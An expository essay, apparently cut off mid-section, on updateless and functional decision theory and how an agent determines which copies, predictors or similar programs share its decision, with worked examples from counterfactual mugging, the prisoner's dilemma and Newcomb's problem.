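# Which agents share a decision: reference classes in updateless decision theory

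## What an updateless agent chooses, and why it must know who is linked

Updateless decision theory (UDT) is a theory of rational choice in which an agent should act on the plan that looked best before it had observed anything. Wei Dai proposed it in 2009 in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, where much of the later work has also appeared in posts and comment threads. UDT matters most when the same decision is made in several places, either because an agent has copies that think exactly as it does or because somebody has predicted its choice by working through its reasoning in advance. An agent following UDT treats all of these as a single choice. Agents that share a decision in this way are *linked*, and the set of agents linked to a given agent is its *reference class*. (Writers on probability use the phrase differently, for the set of observers from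 which a person should consider themselves randomly drawn.) UDT has no general procedure for working out which agents belong to this set, and in some problems the answer changes what the agent should do.

### Choosing before looking

A decision theory is a rule that takes what an agent believes, wants and can do, and returns a choice. Most theories in this debate are based on expected utility. For each option, the agent multiplies a number for how good each outcome is by how likely that outcome is under the option, then adds up the results. It takes the option with the highest total. The theories differ over what "how likely under the option" means. Causal decision theory counts only the effects of the action. Evidential decision theory treats the action as evidence, so an option can score well because it is a sign of a good outcome, even if it does nothing to cause one. Both theories use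 the agent's present beliefs, which take into account everything it has seen.

The standard case where UDT differs from both is counterfactual mugging, which Vladimir Nesov described in *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). Omega, an imaginary being that predicts people reliably and never lies, tosses a fair coin. On one result, it asks the agent for $100. On the other, it gives the agent $10,000, but only if it predicted that the agent would have handed over the $100. The agent learns all this only after the coin has landed and Omega is asking for the $100. Paying now gains the agent nothing, but before the toss it would have committed to paying if it could.

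Dai wrote the case as a short program in which the agent starts with $100 and Omega asks for the money on heads. An agent that pays ends with $0 on heads and $10,100 on tails, an average of (0 + 10,100)/2 = $5,050. An agent that refuses ends with $100 either way. The difference of $4,950 is also the expected gain in Nesov's original. Paying can be better even if Omega's predictions are far from perfect. Suppose Omega predicts payment with probability *a* for agents that would pay and *b* for agents that wouldn't. Paying then averages 50 + 5,000*a* dollars and refusing averages 100 + 5,000*b*, so paying is better whenever *a* exceeds *b* by more than one percentage point. If the prediction has nothing to do with how the agent decides, *a* and *b* are equal and the agent should keep its money.

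Causal and evidential agents both refuse in the moment, but both would see the value of agreeing if asked early enough. LessWrong's reference article *Updateless Decision Theory* describes this conflict between earlier and later wishes, called dynamic inconsistency, as the fundamental problem that UDT is meant to fix. A causal agent will bind itself to agree only before Omega has scanned it for the prediction, because nothing it does afterwards can cause the prediction to change. An evidential agent will bind itself at any time until it learns how the coin fell.

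Many people still find paying absurd, and given what the agent now knows, paying only loses it money. *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT*, a post from 2023, lists four reasons an agent might pay anyway. It might have resolved long ago to honour every bargain it would have wanted to make, though this doesn't help an agent that meets Omega before resolving anything. It might care what happens in the world where the coin fell the other way. It might suspect that it is itself the simulation Omega is running. Or it might have rejected every rival theory, which the post presents as the strongest reason. This dispute is separate from the question of who is linked, which even someone fully convinced of UDT must answer before applying it.

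### The rule

*SUDT*, a post that strips the theory down to a toy version, has the cleanest statement of the rule. There is a set of possible worlds, a set of situations in which the agent might have to act, and a list of actions for each situation. A *policy* is a complete map from situations to actions. The agent should choose the policy π for which this sum is largest:

> EU(π) = Σ P(w) × U(w, π), summed over all possible worlds w

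P(w) is the prior probability of world w, before any observation. U(w, π) is how good w is when every instance of the agent in it follows π. An instance is any place where the agent's program runs, including inside someone's prediction. Counterfactual mugging has two worlds, each with probability 1/2, and only one situation that calls for a choice, so there are two policies, with totals of 5,050 and 100.

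An observation doesn't change anything in the sum. It only picks out which entry of the policy to act on. The agent still mostly takes evidence into account. *Another attempt to explain UDT* (cousin_it, 2010) points out that worlds the choice at hand can't affect add the same amount to the total whichever way the agent chooses, so they drop out of the comparison. Dai's own example is an urn with five red balls and five white ones. Before each draw, the agent states a probability that the next ball will be red and gets a logarithmic score for accuracy. The policy with the best average score over all possible orders of drawing is to state the share of red balls among those left, which is 1/2 at first, then 4/9 if the first ball was red. Someone who updates on the evidence in the normal way would give the same answers.

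Dai's first version, now called UDT1, chooses an output for the input it receives rather than a whole policy. *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister, 2011) formalizes both UDT1 and its successor, UDT1.1. Given an input X, a UDT1 agent computes Σ M(X, Y, E) × U(E) for each possible output Y and returns the best Y. Here E runs over the possible histories of the worlds the agent cares about, and M(X, Y, E) is the probability that E comes about if the agent's program returns Y on input X. A UDT1.1 agent instead computes Σ M(f, E) × U(E) for every mapping f from inputs to outputs that it might be implementing, finds the best one, and only then looks up what that mapping prescribes for X.

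An example from LessWrong shows how UDT1 and UDT1.1 differ. Someone flips a coin, shows it to the agent and offers a choice between $10 and $20. They also simulate what the agent would have chosen had the coin landed the other way, and pay nothing if the two choices differ. A UDT1 agent that expects its counterpart to choose $10 does best by choosing $10 too, and the counterpart can reason the same way, so both can settle on $10. A UDT1.1 agent instead compares the four possible mappings from coin result to choice. Always choosing $10 yields $10, always choosing $20 yields $20, and the two mixed mappings yield nothing, so it chooses $20 whatever the coin shows. If the money were paid only when the choices differed, the mixed mappings would be best, and the two instances of the agent would choose differently. Under UDT1.1, then, being linked means sharing a policy, and agents who share a policy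 can act differently when their inputs differ.

The hard part of both versions is M, which Dai called a "mathematical intuition" while leaving open how an agent would acquire one. If the agent's returning Y makes it more likely that some other program also returns Y, M must already include that fact, because the formula takes it as given.

### The same payoffs, two answers

The gap is easy to see in a prisoner's dilemma, where two players each choose, without communicating, whether to cooperate or defect. The first number in each cell is the agent's payoff, and the second is the other player's.

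| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Agent cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Agent defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose first that the other player is the agent's twin, an exact copy running the same program on the same input. The two will make the same choice. Either both cooperate and get 3 each, or both defect and get 1 each, so the agent should cooperate. Now suppose instead that the other player is a stranger who decides by some unrelated process. Defecting gets the agent 5 instead of 3 if the stranger cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the stranger defects, so the agent should defect.

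Both cases have the same payoffs and the same rule. They differ only in whether "every instance of the agent" includes the other player, which the sum does not determine. Whoever specifies the problem decides this by using the agent's program for one player or for both in the world program, which describes the problem as a program that calls the agent's program wherever the agent acts.

The answer looks easy at the two ends. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) has a good example of the end where the agents are strangers, in which two employees, Alice and Sue, learn that trusted staff may now authorise payments to themselves. Neither knows much about how the other makes decisions, and both are certain that they will never be in this situation again. The paper concludes that defecting is correct, and UDT recommends the same if the two are not linked.

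Cases between these extremes quickly become unclear. In the comments on *Towards a New Decision Theory*, one reader imagined two people who each design an AI. The AIs play a single prisoner's dilemma with their source code hidden from each other, and each designer collects their own AI's score. The reader thought it reasonable for the two humans to defect if they were playing in person, and argued that they should then want their AIs to defect too, even if this means writing an exception into an otherwise updateless algorithm. Even if both AIs run UDT, it isn't clear that either should count the other as an instance of itself.

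### Linked in fact, or linked by choice

Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, defines a *linking* between two agents' decisions as a restriction on the joint decisions they could reach. The prisoner's dilemma has four joint decisions. The linking "we will choose the same" leaves only mutual cooperation and mutual defection, while "we will choose opposite ways" leaves the other two.

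A linking in this sense can be false, and Armstrong next asks what happens when both agents believe it. If both believe that they will choose the same, each compares 3 with 1 and cooperates, so they do choose the same. If both believe that they will choose opposite ways, each compares 5 (for defecting while the other cooperates) with 0 and defects. They have then chosen the same, so the belief was false. Armstrong calls a linking *self-confirming* if both agents' believing it leads them to decisions that make it true. Awkwardly, more than one linking can be self-confirming. He notes that causal decision theory amounts to another one, on which the other agent will maximise its utility as if the two decisions were independent. If both agents believe this, they both defect, get 1 each, and are right about each other.

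People use "linked" in two senses. One is a factual claim that decisions will match, or that one is good evidence about the other. Two runs of one program on one input are linked in this sense, whatever anybody thinks about it. Dai extended the idea to a different program that always gives the same output as the agent's, since choosing one output logically fixes the other. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) gives a more recent factual account, in which an agent predicts the world by Bayesian methods and conditions those predictions on its own action. The predictions can then reflect the agent's similarity to other agents. This approach avoids logical counterfactuals, which are claims about what would follow if a program returned something that it does not in fact return. Nobody has managed to formalise these properly.

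At other times, "linked" means that the agents *should* choose together, as if one person were picking a policy for all of them. Armstrong's anthropic decision theory is a practical proposal of roughly this kind. An agent following it adopts a self-confirming linking with any other agent that would do the same. Armstrong does not call it the ideal theory, and he thinks it is incomplete without an agreed way to divide the gains when the agents are not alike.

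The two readings are easy to confuse. In one example in *SUDT*, a million people with the same goal are in separate rooms, and any of them could in principle answer differently from the rest. *SUDT* recommends a policy for everybody to follow, which is a norm. It then argues that their choices are linked, because they are all good reasoners using the same theory and so will answer alike. That is a prediction, and it could fail even if the recommendation still seemed sensible.

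On the payoffs in the table, Alice and Sue would both do better by choosing together than by defecting, so there is some case for saying that they ought to. But if Alice acts on that thought and Sue doesn't, Alice gets 0. Recommending joint choice links them only if both will actually follow the recommendation. Joining is also not always in an agent's interest. In a comment on cousin_it's post thirteen years after it appeared, Dai described a population of agents who cooperate with their own kind, one of whom mutates into a causal decision theorist. Everyone knows that this has happened, but not to whom. The others go on cooperating because a random partner is still probably one of them, and the mutant defects against them and gets 5 where they get 3. Dai pointed out that the mutant would have good reason to be very careful *not* to become correlated with the rest.

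### What UDT needs from outside

*Disentangling four motivations* says that UDT has "a bunch of free parameters" and that nobody knows how to set them. The three that matter here are the prior, the reference class, and a set of caring weights, which fix how much each linked agent's welfare counts in the utility function.

Changing any one of the three can reverse the answer in counterfactual mugging. With Dai's figures, paying is right only if the prior probability of heads, the result on which Omega asks for money, is below 100/101, or about 99%. Omega's prediction must also be linked to the agent's choice, and the agent must care at least a little about what happens in the world where the coin landed tails. An agent that gives that world no weight compares $0 with $100 and refuses. cousin_it remarked that UDT can run on top of any prior, and when a reader raised the case of the uncaring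 agent, *SUDT*'s author replied that an agent's values are part of the problem and aren't set by the decision theory. It is harder to take the reference class as given in this way, because whether an agent shares a decision with somebody else depends on the other party too.

The relation "is linked to" also has to be an *equivalence relation*. Such a relation is reflexive (everything stands in the relation to itself), symmetric (if it holds in one direction, it holds in both), and transitive (if it holds between a first thing and a second, and between the second and a third, it holds between the first and the third). An everyday example is "was born in the same month as", which sorts the pupils of a school into at most twelve groups, with every pupil in exactly one. If "is linked to" were not transitive, Ann could be linked to Bob and Bob to Carol without Ann being linked to Carol. Bob's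 action would then belong to two separate choices of policy, one made with Ann and one with Carol, and the two policies might require him to act differently.

Many natural relations are not transitive. In a terrace, number 1 shares a wall with number 3, and number 3 with number 5, but number 1 doesn't share a wall with number 5. The *transitive closure* of a relation also joins any two things connected by a chain, so it puts every house in the row in one set. One proposal for finding reference classes combines two tests, shared goals and common ancestry, using a closure of this kind. One problem is that adding a single member can merge two sets. If there is an empty plot halfway along the street, the closure gives two sets of houses, and a new house that fills the plot merges them, even though the houses at the far ends haven't changed.

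## Finding every place where the agent's program runs

Applying UDT to a problem starts with writing the world program and marking each point where it depends on the agent. One such point is easy to spot in Dai's code for counterfactual mugging, where the branch for heads calls the agent's program, S, directly. The branch for tails calls a different function, which represents Omega's prediction. Dai left out what that function contains, so the agent has to look inside it and judge how closely its result follows what S would return. The function contains a second call to S if Omega predicts by running S, but not if Omega predicts by consulting the agent's horoscope.

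The agent's program can also appear under another name. Suppose a world program runs two programs called agent1 and agent2, and the agent knows its own code only as agent3. The world program never mentions agent3, but if the agent can prove that agent1 and agent2 both return whatever agent3 returns, it can treat both as its own decision. So the agent has to find the calls by inference, which requires a rule for which inferences count.

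### From exact copies to partial agreement

*Towards a New Decision Theory* starts with a strict criterion, which it later loosens. A place in the world program counts only if it calls S on the same input X, where X contains all the agent's memories and everything it has sensed. This includes an exact copy in an identical situation and a predictor that runs a faithful simulation. But if the agent sits in a red room and its twin in a blue one, their inputs differ, so choosing an output for "red room" doesn't settle what the twin does. UDT1.1 avoids this problem because its mapping covers both rooms, but the agent and its twin must still both be running S.

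Different programs whose output always matches that of S also count, such as a copy rewritten in another programming language. They needn't share any history with the agent. For example, one participant in a later discussion imagined the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules, running for so long that evolution inside it produced a structure logically equivalent to the agent's code. No general procedure can decide, for every pair of programs, whether they are equivalent, so an agent may share its decision with programs that it will never identify.

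In the two loosest relationships Dai lists, a program returns only the first bit of S's output, or agrees with S on some inputs but not others. Suppose S outputs two bits, the first for whether to cooperate and the second for whether to shake hands afterwards. A program that returns only the first bit cooperates exactly when S does. Two bargaining programs would have the second relationship if they responded to price offers in the same way and had nothing else in common.

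Cases like these are more realistic than perfect copies, but they don't give the equivalence relation that a reference class needs. The output of S determines the output of the first-bit program, but the first-bit program's output doesn't determine the handshake, so the relation isn't symmetric. Partial agreement isn't transitive, because programs A and B may agree about prices, and B and C about delivery dates, while A and C agree about nothing. Requiring all the programs to agree on a single fixed set of inputs restores transitivity, but the resulting link holds for only one kind of problem.

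Dai later explained that he had also meant UDT to handle parts of the world that only correlate with the agent, with the strength of the connection given by the "mathematical intuition" M. So he never intended a sharp boundary, and how to treat weaker similarities is a separate problem. But even an exact match in output doesn't show that a program is an instance of the agent. If S cooperates today, its output will match that of a program that returns "cooperate" on every input. That program clearly isn't an instance of the agent, because it would still have cooperated if S had defected. However, S is a particular program with a particular output on today's input, so "if S had defected" may describe something mathematically impossible.

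### What program is the agent?

All of these criteria start from S, as if the agent already knew which program it was. In 2009 the economist Robin Hanson, responding to Eliezer Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory, asked how an agent could know this. That theory, a close relative of UDT, tells agents to choose as though they controlled the output of the abstract computation they implement. An agent that regards the laws of physics as its program would then choose as though it controlled every object in the universe, while one that regards each distinct physical state as a separate program would choose as though it controlled only itself at that moment.

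These descriptions lead to opposite choices in the prisoner's dilemma. If the laws of physics are the program, the agent's decision also determines a complete stranger's choice, so the agent should cooperate with the stranger. If every physical state is a separate program, the agent should defect even against an exact twin, because the twin's atoms are in another room and the twin therefore runs a different program.

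One participant in the discussion tried to narrow down what counts as the agent's program by giving a clear case on each side. If a crash-test dummy in the agent's place would behave the same way, as when someone pushes it off a cliff, the behaviour belongs to the data. If the agent writes down a plan and then walks off to carry it out, the behaviour belongs to the program. This excludes the laws of physics from the program but leaves a lot of room for argument about moods and habits. Another participant pointed out that causal decision theory also needs some view of identity, since a player in the prisoner's dilemma could in principle identify with both prisoners and choose among all four joint outcomes. That's true, but causal decision theorists agree in practice about what one player's options are, while people disagree about how to apply UDT in exactly the cases it was designed for.

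Yudkowsky replied that an agent doesn't need to pick one description. Suppose someone types 3 + 3 into a pocket calculator and sees a 6. They can take this as a fact about arithmetic, as a fact about what circuits of this design display, or just as evidence that 3 + 3 is even. These readings may lead to different conclusions about a second calculator, but the conclusions won't contradict each other if the reasoning is sound. In the same way, an agent can use several descriptions of itself at once and work out what follows about other programs with general mathematical reasoning.

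Suppose two AIs run the same planning code with different settings files, one of which makes the planner slightly more cautious. The AIs play a single prisoner's dilemma. The cautious AI can describe itself as the planner, as the planner with cautious settings, or as one particular machine. Whichever description it starts from, it can conclude that both AIs will make the same choice if it can prove that the settings don't affect that choice. Without such a proof, having several descriptions doesn't help.

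A participant made much the same complaint, saying that someone who knew how to infer the opponent's decision from their own wouldn't need to ask which program they were. Yudkowsky answered that a spectator would face the same difficulty. A spectator who knew part of each player's code and then learnt one player's move would still have to decide what to infer about the other's, so the problem belongs to the general theory of logical reasoning, not just to decision theory.

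This is less reassuring because, as Yudkowsky noted, the spectator and the player have different problems. A spectator who sees a good reasoner defect can infer that defecting had the higher expected utility. A player who only *supposes* that it defects must not infer this, or it could justify any option by supposing that it had chosen it. But it does need to infer that a similar player would also defect. Yudkowsky had two ideas for blocking the first inference while allowing the second, and he presented neither as finished.

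Dai suggested taking the split into program and data as an input to the theory, just as evidential decision theory takes the prior and the utility function as inputs. He thought most problems have an obvious split, even if nobody can yet state the criteria for it, and he asked for a counterexample. Hanson replied that the split rarely seemed obvious to him. Others pointed out that an AI's designers will usually have separated program from data while building it, so the AI can take their split as given.

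The two AIs with settings files look like a counterexample, even though somebody designed them. If the settings count as data, both AIs run the same program on different inputs, and UDT1.1 selects the best mapping from settings to actions. With the payoffs used earlier, always cooperating gives each AI 3 and always defecting gives each 1. A mapping that makes one cooperate and the other defect gives the cooperator 0 and the defector 5, an average of 2.5 for an agent that might turn out to be either, so the best mapping makes both cooperate. If the settings count as part of the program, the AIs run different programs, neither counts the other as an instance of itself, and both defect, although the machines are the same in both cases. If one AI's designers treated the settings as data and the other's treated them as part of the program, the first AI would count the second as an instance of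 itself, but the second would not count the first.

A third proposal in the discussion was that the program is everything the agent can fully control and hold constant across all the situations in the problem, and that everything else is data. In ordinary game theory, the program is a complete strategy, memorised before play begins. For a company reacting to a market, the program is whatever produces the company's decisions. If office politics matter to the problem, the program is only one employee, and if weakness of will matters, it is only part of that employee's mind. On this view, whether something is program or data depends on the problem.

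This suits problems where one agent faces several possible situations. For the two AIs, the program seems to be the planner, since the planner stays the same while the settings vary. But the definition also requires *control*. Each AI controls the planner in its own machine, but the definition was itself supposed to settle whether it also controls the planner in the other machine. Without the control requirement, the laws of physics would again qualify as the program, because they are the same in every situation.

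### Two world programs for the same facts

Gary Drescher found a related problem in the way Dai writes world programs, using a version of Newcomb's problem as his example. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) describes the ordinary problem, in which box A contains $1,000 and box B contains either $1 million or nothing. The agent can take B alone or take both boxes. A reliable predictor has put the million in B only if she predicted that the agent would leave A behind. In the transparent version, which the paper credits to Drescher, the agent can see into both boxes, and the predictor fills B only if she predicts that the agent would leave A behind on seeing that B is full.

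Drescher and Dai were discussing a more elaborate case that also involved a digit of pi. Without the digit, and with a perfect predictor, Dai's way of writing the problem looks like this:

```
def P():
    B_is_full = (S("full") == "B only")
    if B_is_full:
        choice = S("full")
    else:
        choice = S("empty")
    return payout(B_is_full, choice)
```

The first line of the function is the prediction, and it calls S. Drescher's alternative changes only that line:

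```
def P1():
    B_is_full = (S1("full") == "B only")
    if B_is_full:
        choice = S("full")
    else:
        choice = S("empty")
    return payout(B_is_full, choice)
```

S1 is a constant, a program that stays the same when the agent considers different outputs for S. A matching program, P2, uses a constant S2 that makes the opposite prediction. The payouts below assume that the agent takes both boxes if B is empty.

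| What S returns on seeing B full | P | P1 (constant predicts "B only") | P2 (constant predicts "both") |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| B only | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Both boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

An agent that uses P should take only B. An agent that uses P1 should take both, and under P2 the choice makes no difference, because B is empty and the agent never sees it full. So an agent unsure whether P1 or P2 applies should plan to take both. Yet P and P1 are compatible with the same history. If S returns "B only", S1 is an accurate prediction of it, and both programs pay $1 million. They differ only in what would have happened if S had returned something else. Drescher agreed that P was the right program, but he complained that UDT might be assuming the answer it was meant to find, because whoever wrote S in the first line had already decided that the prediction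 should vary with S.

Dai replied that S is a fixed piece of code, not a variable, and that a real AI would care about all possible world programs. It would work out which one it was in by checking which programs call it with its current memories and observations. In a thought experiment, we assume that Omega has already provided enough evidence about how the problem works. This doesn't help to choose between P and P1, since both call S with the same input and fit the evidence.

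Someone else argued that the world program is part of the problem description, and that Dai had only translated that description into code. On this view, if two translations give different outputs for some combination of inputs, the description must have been underspecified. Drescher answered that the description fully specified the physical set-up but didn't say what would follow from a choice the agent doesn't make, and that working this out is the main job of a decision theory.

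A better reply was that P1 describes a different problem. If S1 has to equal S, the agent never gets to decide anything, and if S1 can differ from S, Omega is predicting somebody else. This explains why P1 looks wrong to anyone who thinks a prediction of the agent should vary with what the agent does. But a causal decision theorist thinks that the prediction is already made, that S1 is a correct record of it, and that P1 is the right program.

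Drescher also suggested telling the agent, as an extra input, that S and S1 are the same. An agent that reasons from this fact can infer the link, as it could with agent1 and agent2, so the same name doesn't have to appear in both lines. I think this is the most promising solution, but it only works if the agent can reason sensibly about S and S1 both returning something that neither actually returns.

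### A link drawn by hand

Functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Soares developed from the same ideas, is an attempt to specify what makes P the right program. *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017), published by MIRI, where both worked, describes the rule as picking whichever output of one's decision algorithm works out best over all its instances. The rule therefore requires an account of what counts as an instance, which Yudkowsky and Soares give in terms of *subjunctive dependence*. When two physical systems compute the same function, the behaviour of both depends subjunctively on that function.

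Two working calculators on opposite sides of the universe will give the same answer to 6288 + 1048, even if humans built one and aliens the other, so subjunctive dependence doesn't require a common cause. Causal dependence is a special case of subjunctive dependence. If a scribe in Paris writes down whatever a calculator displays, what she writes depends on the calculator both causally and subjunctively. A coincidental match isn't subjunctive dependence. If the Paris calculator and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink, buying a green one in Paris wouldn't have changed the colour of the one in Tokyo.

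To turn this into a decision rule, they give the agent a graph as well as a probability distribution. One node represents the output of the agent's decision function, and arrows run from it to everything that depends on that output. The agent sets the node to each option in turn, follows the arrows, and compares the results. In the ordinary Newcomb problem with a predictor who is right 99% of the time, arrows run from the node to both the agent's action and the prediction. Setting the node to "B only" gives 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. Setting it to "both" gives 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. Without the arrow to the prediction, the chance that B is full is the same for both options, so taking both is better by $1,000. Keeping or deleting this arrow makes the same difference as writing S or S1 in the first line of the world program.

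Yudkowsky and Soares don't explain how to find the arrows. They note that Judea Pearl worked out how to infer a causal graph from observation and experiment, but that nobody has done the same for other kinds of subjunctive dependence. They call this "perhaps the largest open problem" in the study of their theory.

It isn't clear how many agents the central node covers. In *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020), all instantiations of a function vary together when an agent imagines choosing differently. But in the 2017 formula, the node stands for the function's output given the agent's own world model, graph and observations. On a strict reading, two agents with even slightly different beliefs have different nodes, and whoever draws the graph must add any connection between them separately.

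Schwarz (2018), in *On Functional Decision Theory*, reads the theory much more broadly. On his reading, supposing that the theory recommends taking both boxes means supposing that every agent who ever followed it would take both. His example is someone deciding whether to have children. They are sure that having children would make them miserable, but they believe that their father faced the same choice and followed the same theory. If the theory had recommended against children, they would probably not exist, so the theory recommends having children. Hanson's question arises again here, because whether father and child share a node depends on whether one describes the function as "the theory, applied to this choice" or as "the theory, applied to this person's beliefs".

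Schwarz also worries about supposing that the function returns something else. In mathematics, anything follows from a falsehood, so if the function in fact recommends B only, supposing otherwise lets one derive that the box is empty, that it is full, and that it contains a round square. He also asks what should happen to the function's answers in *other* problems. If they can change too, the theory might recommend an act because a different act has advantages in a different situation. Kocurek's *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* also treats the lack of a theory of counterpossibles (conditionals with an impossible "if" clause) as one of the main challenges for the approach. Yudkowsky and Soares accept the gap but consider it technical, since mathematicians reason comfortably about conjectures that may turn out to be contradictory.

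In June 2026, Beren Millidge proposed a formulation that avoids the special operators. The environment is a program that takes a policy as its argument and returns a utility. The agent searches all possible policies and picks the one with the highest utility. In a prisoner's dilemma against a twin, the environment runs the policy once for the agent's move and again for the twin's. With Millidge's payoffs, the environment returns 10 for "cooperate" and −5 for "defect", so the agent picks "cooperate" without any theory of impossible worlds. Newcomb's problem has nearly the same structure, except that the second run represents Omega's prediction.

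Millidge obtains causal decision theory by adding one line, which overwrites the agent's choice after Omega has made its prediction. This is like a cosmic ray flipping a bit in the agent's hardware at the last moment, so that an agent built to take one box takes both and gets all the money. If such interventions are possible and Omega can't foresee them, Millidge thinks taking both boxes is correct. The dispute between the theories is then about what the environment is like. Drescher's P1 also breaks the link between prediction and choice, but it does so by holding the prediction fixed and letting the choice vary.

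Once somebody has written the environment program, the search is well defined and makes the assumption behind each answer easy to see. But Millidge links the twin to the agent by hand, writing the line for the twin's move so that it runs the agent's policy. For the two AIs with different settings files, the search doesn't help decide whether that line should run the same policy, the same policy with a different input, or another program. Millidge treats writing the environment program as a practical problem that every decision theory shares. Drescher's example suggests that the problem isn't only practical, because someone who knew all the physical facts could still write either P or P1.

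### Whether there is a fact about which program is running

These approaches all assume that a physical process runs some definite program or computes some definite function. William MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, denies this. He imagines an ordinary calculator and a foreign one that is identical except that it shows a minus sign exactly when the ordinary one doesn't. Asked for 2 + 2, it displays −4. If "−" has its usual meaning, the foreign calculator computes the sum and then returns its negative, so the two machines run different algorithms. If people in that country use "−" to mark positive numbers, the machines run the same algorithm and differ only in notation. MacAskill thinks there is no deeper fact about which interpretation is right. If so, there is also no fact about whether a predictor's simulation runs the agent's algorithm, and whether someone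 facing Newcomb's problem should take one box or two depends on an arbitrary choice of interpretation.

Philosophers have tried to say when two physical processes perform the same computation, usually by mapping physical states onto computational ones. MacAskill objects that too many mappings work, so a single process runs many algorithms at once. Some part of the US economy might happen to match the agent's decision algorithm under one of these mappings. The agent would then have to imagine the economy changing along with its choice of boxes, even though the economy is plainly irrelevant to that choice.

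He also argues that even a definite notion of "same algorithm" would leave out most predictors. A predictor in Newcomb's problem might rely on a person's nationality, if Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two, or on the person's past choices. Neither method involves running anything like the person's algorithm. Functional decision theory would then recommend taking both boxes in most versions of Newcomb's problem, which was supposed to motivate the theory.

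One answer to the calculator example is that subjunctive dependence concerns functions and doesn't require matching outputs. Counting sort and quicksort, for instance, are different algorithms for the same function. The foreign calculator computes a different function from the ordinary one, but it appears to work out the ordinary answer first and then change the sign, so both depend on the ordinary function. A critic asked why one couldn't equally say that the ordinary calculator starts from the foreign answer and removes the sign. The reply was that the direction doesn't matter, because it is enough that each display determines the other for every sum.

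*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* (2026) turns this idea into a decision procedure. It counts two functions *f* and *g* as isomorphic if there is a reversible relabelling *a* of inputs and a reversible relabelling *b* of outputs such that *g*(*a*(*x*)) = *b*(*f*(*x*)) for every input *x* that matters. For the calculators, *a* leaves the sum alone and *b* flips the sign, so nobody has to decide what the minus sign means. The agent first works out what causal decision theory recommends and how much utility to expect from it. It then looks for likely isomorphisms between its own decision process and other parts of the world, and switches to a different action only if one of them offers more utility than that.

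Suppose that, in the same prisoner's dilemma, the agent gives probability *p* to an isomorphism on which the other player will do whatever the agent does. If it would otherwise expect the other player to defect, causal decision theory recommends defecting, for a payoff of 1. Cooperating gives 3 if the isomorphism is real and 0 if it isn't, so the agent should cooperate when 3*p* is greater than 1, or *p* is above one third. But if it would otherwise expect the other player to *cooperate*, the causal payoff from defecting is 5, and cooperating gives only 3 even if the isomorphism is certain. Taken literally, the procedure would have this agent defect against its exact twin. An agent that knew the twin was a copy, and that it was itself about to defect, would soon stop expecting the twin to cooperate, but the procedure seems to need some rule about this.

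The post answers the example of the economy by requiring an isomorphism to be *exploitable*, meaning that the agent can understand it and gain by acting on it. Nobody has proposed an exploitable isomorphism between a person's brain and the economy. The agent looks for exploitable isomorphisms using the ordinary methods people use to judge whether two processes compute the same thing. Exact copies need almost no checking. Identical code on different hardware has to be checked for faults and timing differences. If the code is hidden, one can feed both processes many inputs to look for a case where their outputs differ, and test a predictor's record with randomised trials. A fixed nationality doesn't qualify because it doesn't vary with the choice, and according to the post, the agent should take both boxes against a predictor who relies on it.

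This handles the calculators well, but it makes the link depend on which agent is looking for it. The post acknowledges that agents with different abilities to find isomorphisms will decide differently. That may be reasonable advice for each agent, but it gives up on a reference class that all its members would recognise. Allowing relabellings also risks counting coincidences as matches. A choice between cooperating and defecting has two possible outputs, so any event with two outcomes, such as whether it rained in Lagos that morning, can be relabelled to match the actual choice. To exclude the rain, the match has to hold across other cases too, including choices the agent doesn't make. Testing many inputs provides evidence about this, but two programs that agree on a thousand tested inputs can still differ on the one the agent is facing.

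*Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026), by the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, applies the objection to agents who are nearly the same, such as brothers or successive versions of an AI model. The post argues that asking how likely the brother is to cooperate, given that the agent does, turns the theory into an updateless form of evidential decision theory. Suppose a gene makes people take both boxes and the predictor checks only for the gene. Learning that one's algorithm takes one box is then evidence that one lacks the gene, so the agent would take one box, which functional decision theorists reject. Restricting the inference to other *algorithms* doesn't help, since one can add an algorithm that only checks for the gene.

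A commenter replied with a different test, under which two calculators run the same algorithm if knowing one's output helps to work out the other's. This is useful only when the output is hard to compute directly, but it works for an agent that is still deciding, because the agent doesn't yet know its own output. In the commenter's example, an agent is in a red room, and its twin is in a blue room and runs on a programming language with upper and lower case swapped. If the agent's reasoning ends in cooperation, the twin cooperates too, because swapping "red" and "blue" throughout the reasoning leaves every step valid, and translating it into the other language doesn't change what the program does. The agent has proved the link without relying on statistics or on anyone's interpretation of the twin's hardware.

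The proof works only if swapping labels can remove every difference between the twins. Swapping labels can't remove a difference such as a slightly more cautious settings file, so the agent would have to show separately that the extra caution doesn't affect this choice. In the comments on *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics*, one participant argued that until someone can say when two physical structures implement the same function, functional decision theory will cooperate *reliably* only with exact copies of its own source code. By that standard, the two AIs would have no reliable basis for cooperating, even if each were almost certain that the other would reach the same decision.

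## Linking agents who want exactly the same thing

The two AIs have trouble cooperating because each is trying to raise its own score. If both wanted the same outcome, neither would gain by defecting, and it would matter much less whether a settings file counts as part of the program. So a shared goal might link two agents even when nobody can say whether they run the same program.

A commenter on Chris Leong's 2018 post *Decision Theory with F@#!ed-Up Reference Classes* proposed that two agents are in the same reference class if their utility functions are "perfectly cooperative with each other (not selfish)". The other half of the proposal is the test of common ancestry.

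The commenter didn't define "perfectly cooperative", but the natural reading is that the two agents rank all gambles over outcomes in the same way, where a gamble is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. A theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern says that an agent with sufficiently consistent preferences over gambles acts as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function. These preferences fix the function completely, apart from the choice of a zero point and a unit. So agents A and B pass the test exactly when there are constants *a* and *c*, with *a* greater than 0, such that

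> U_B(x) = a × U_A(x) + c, for every outcome x

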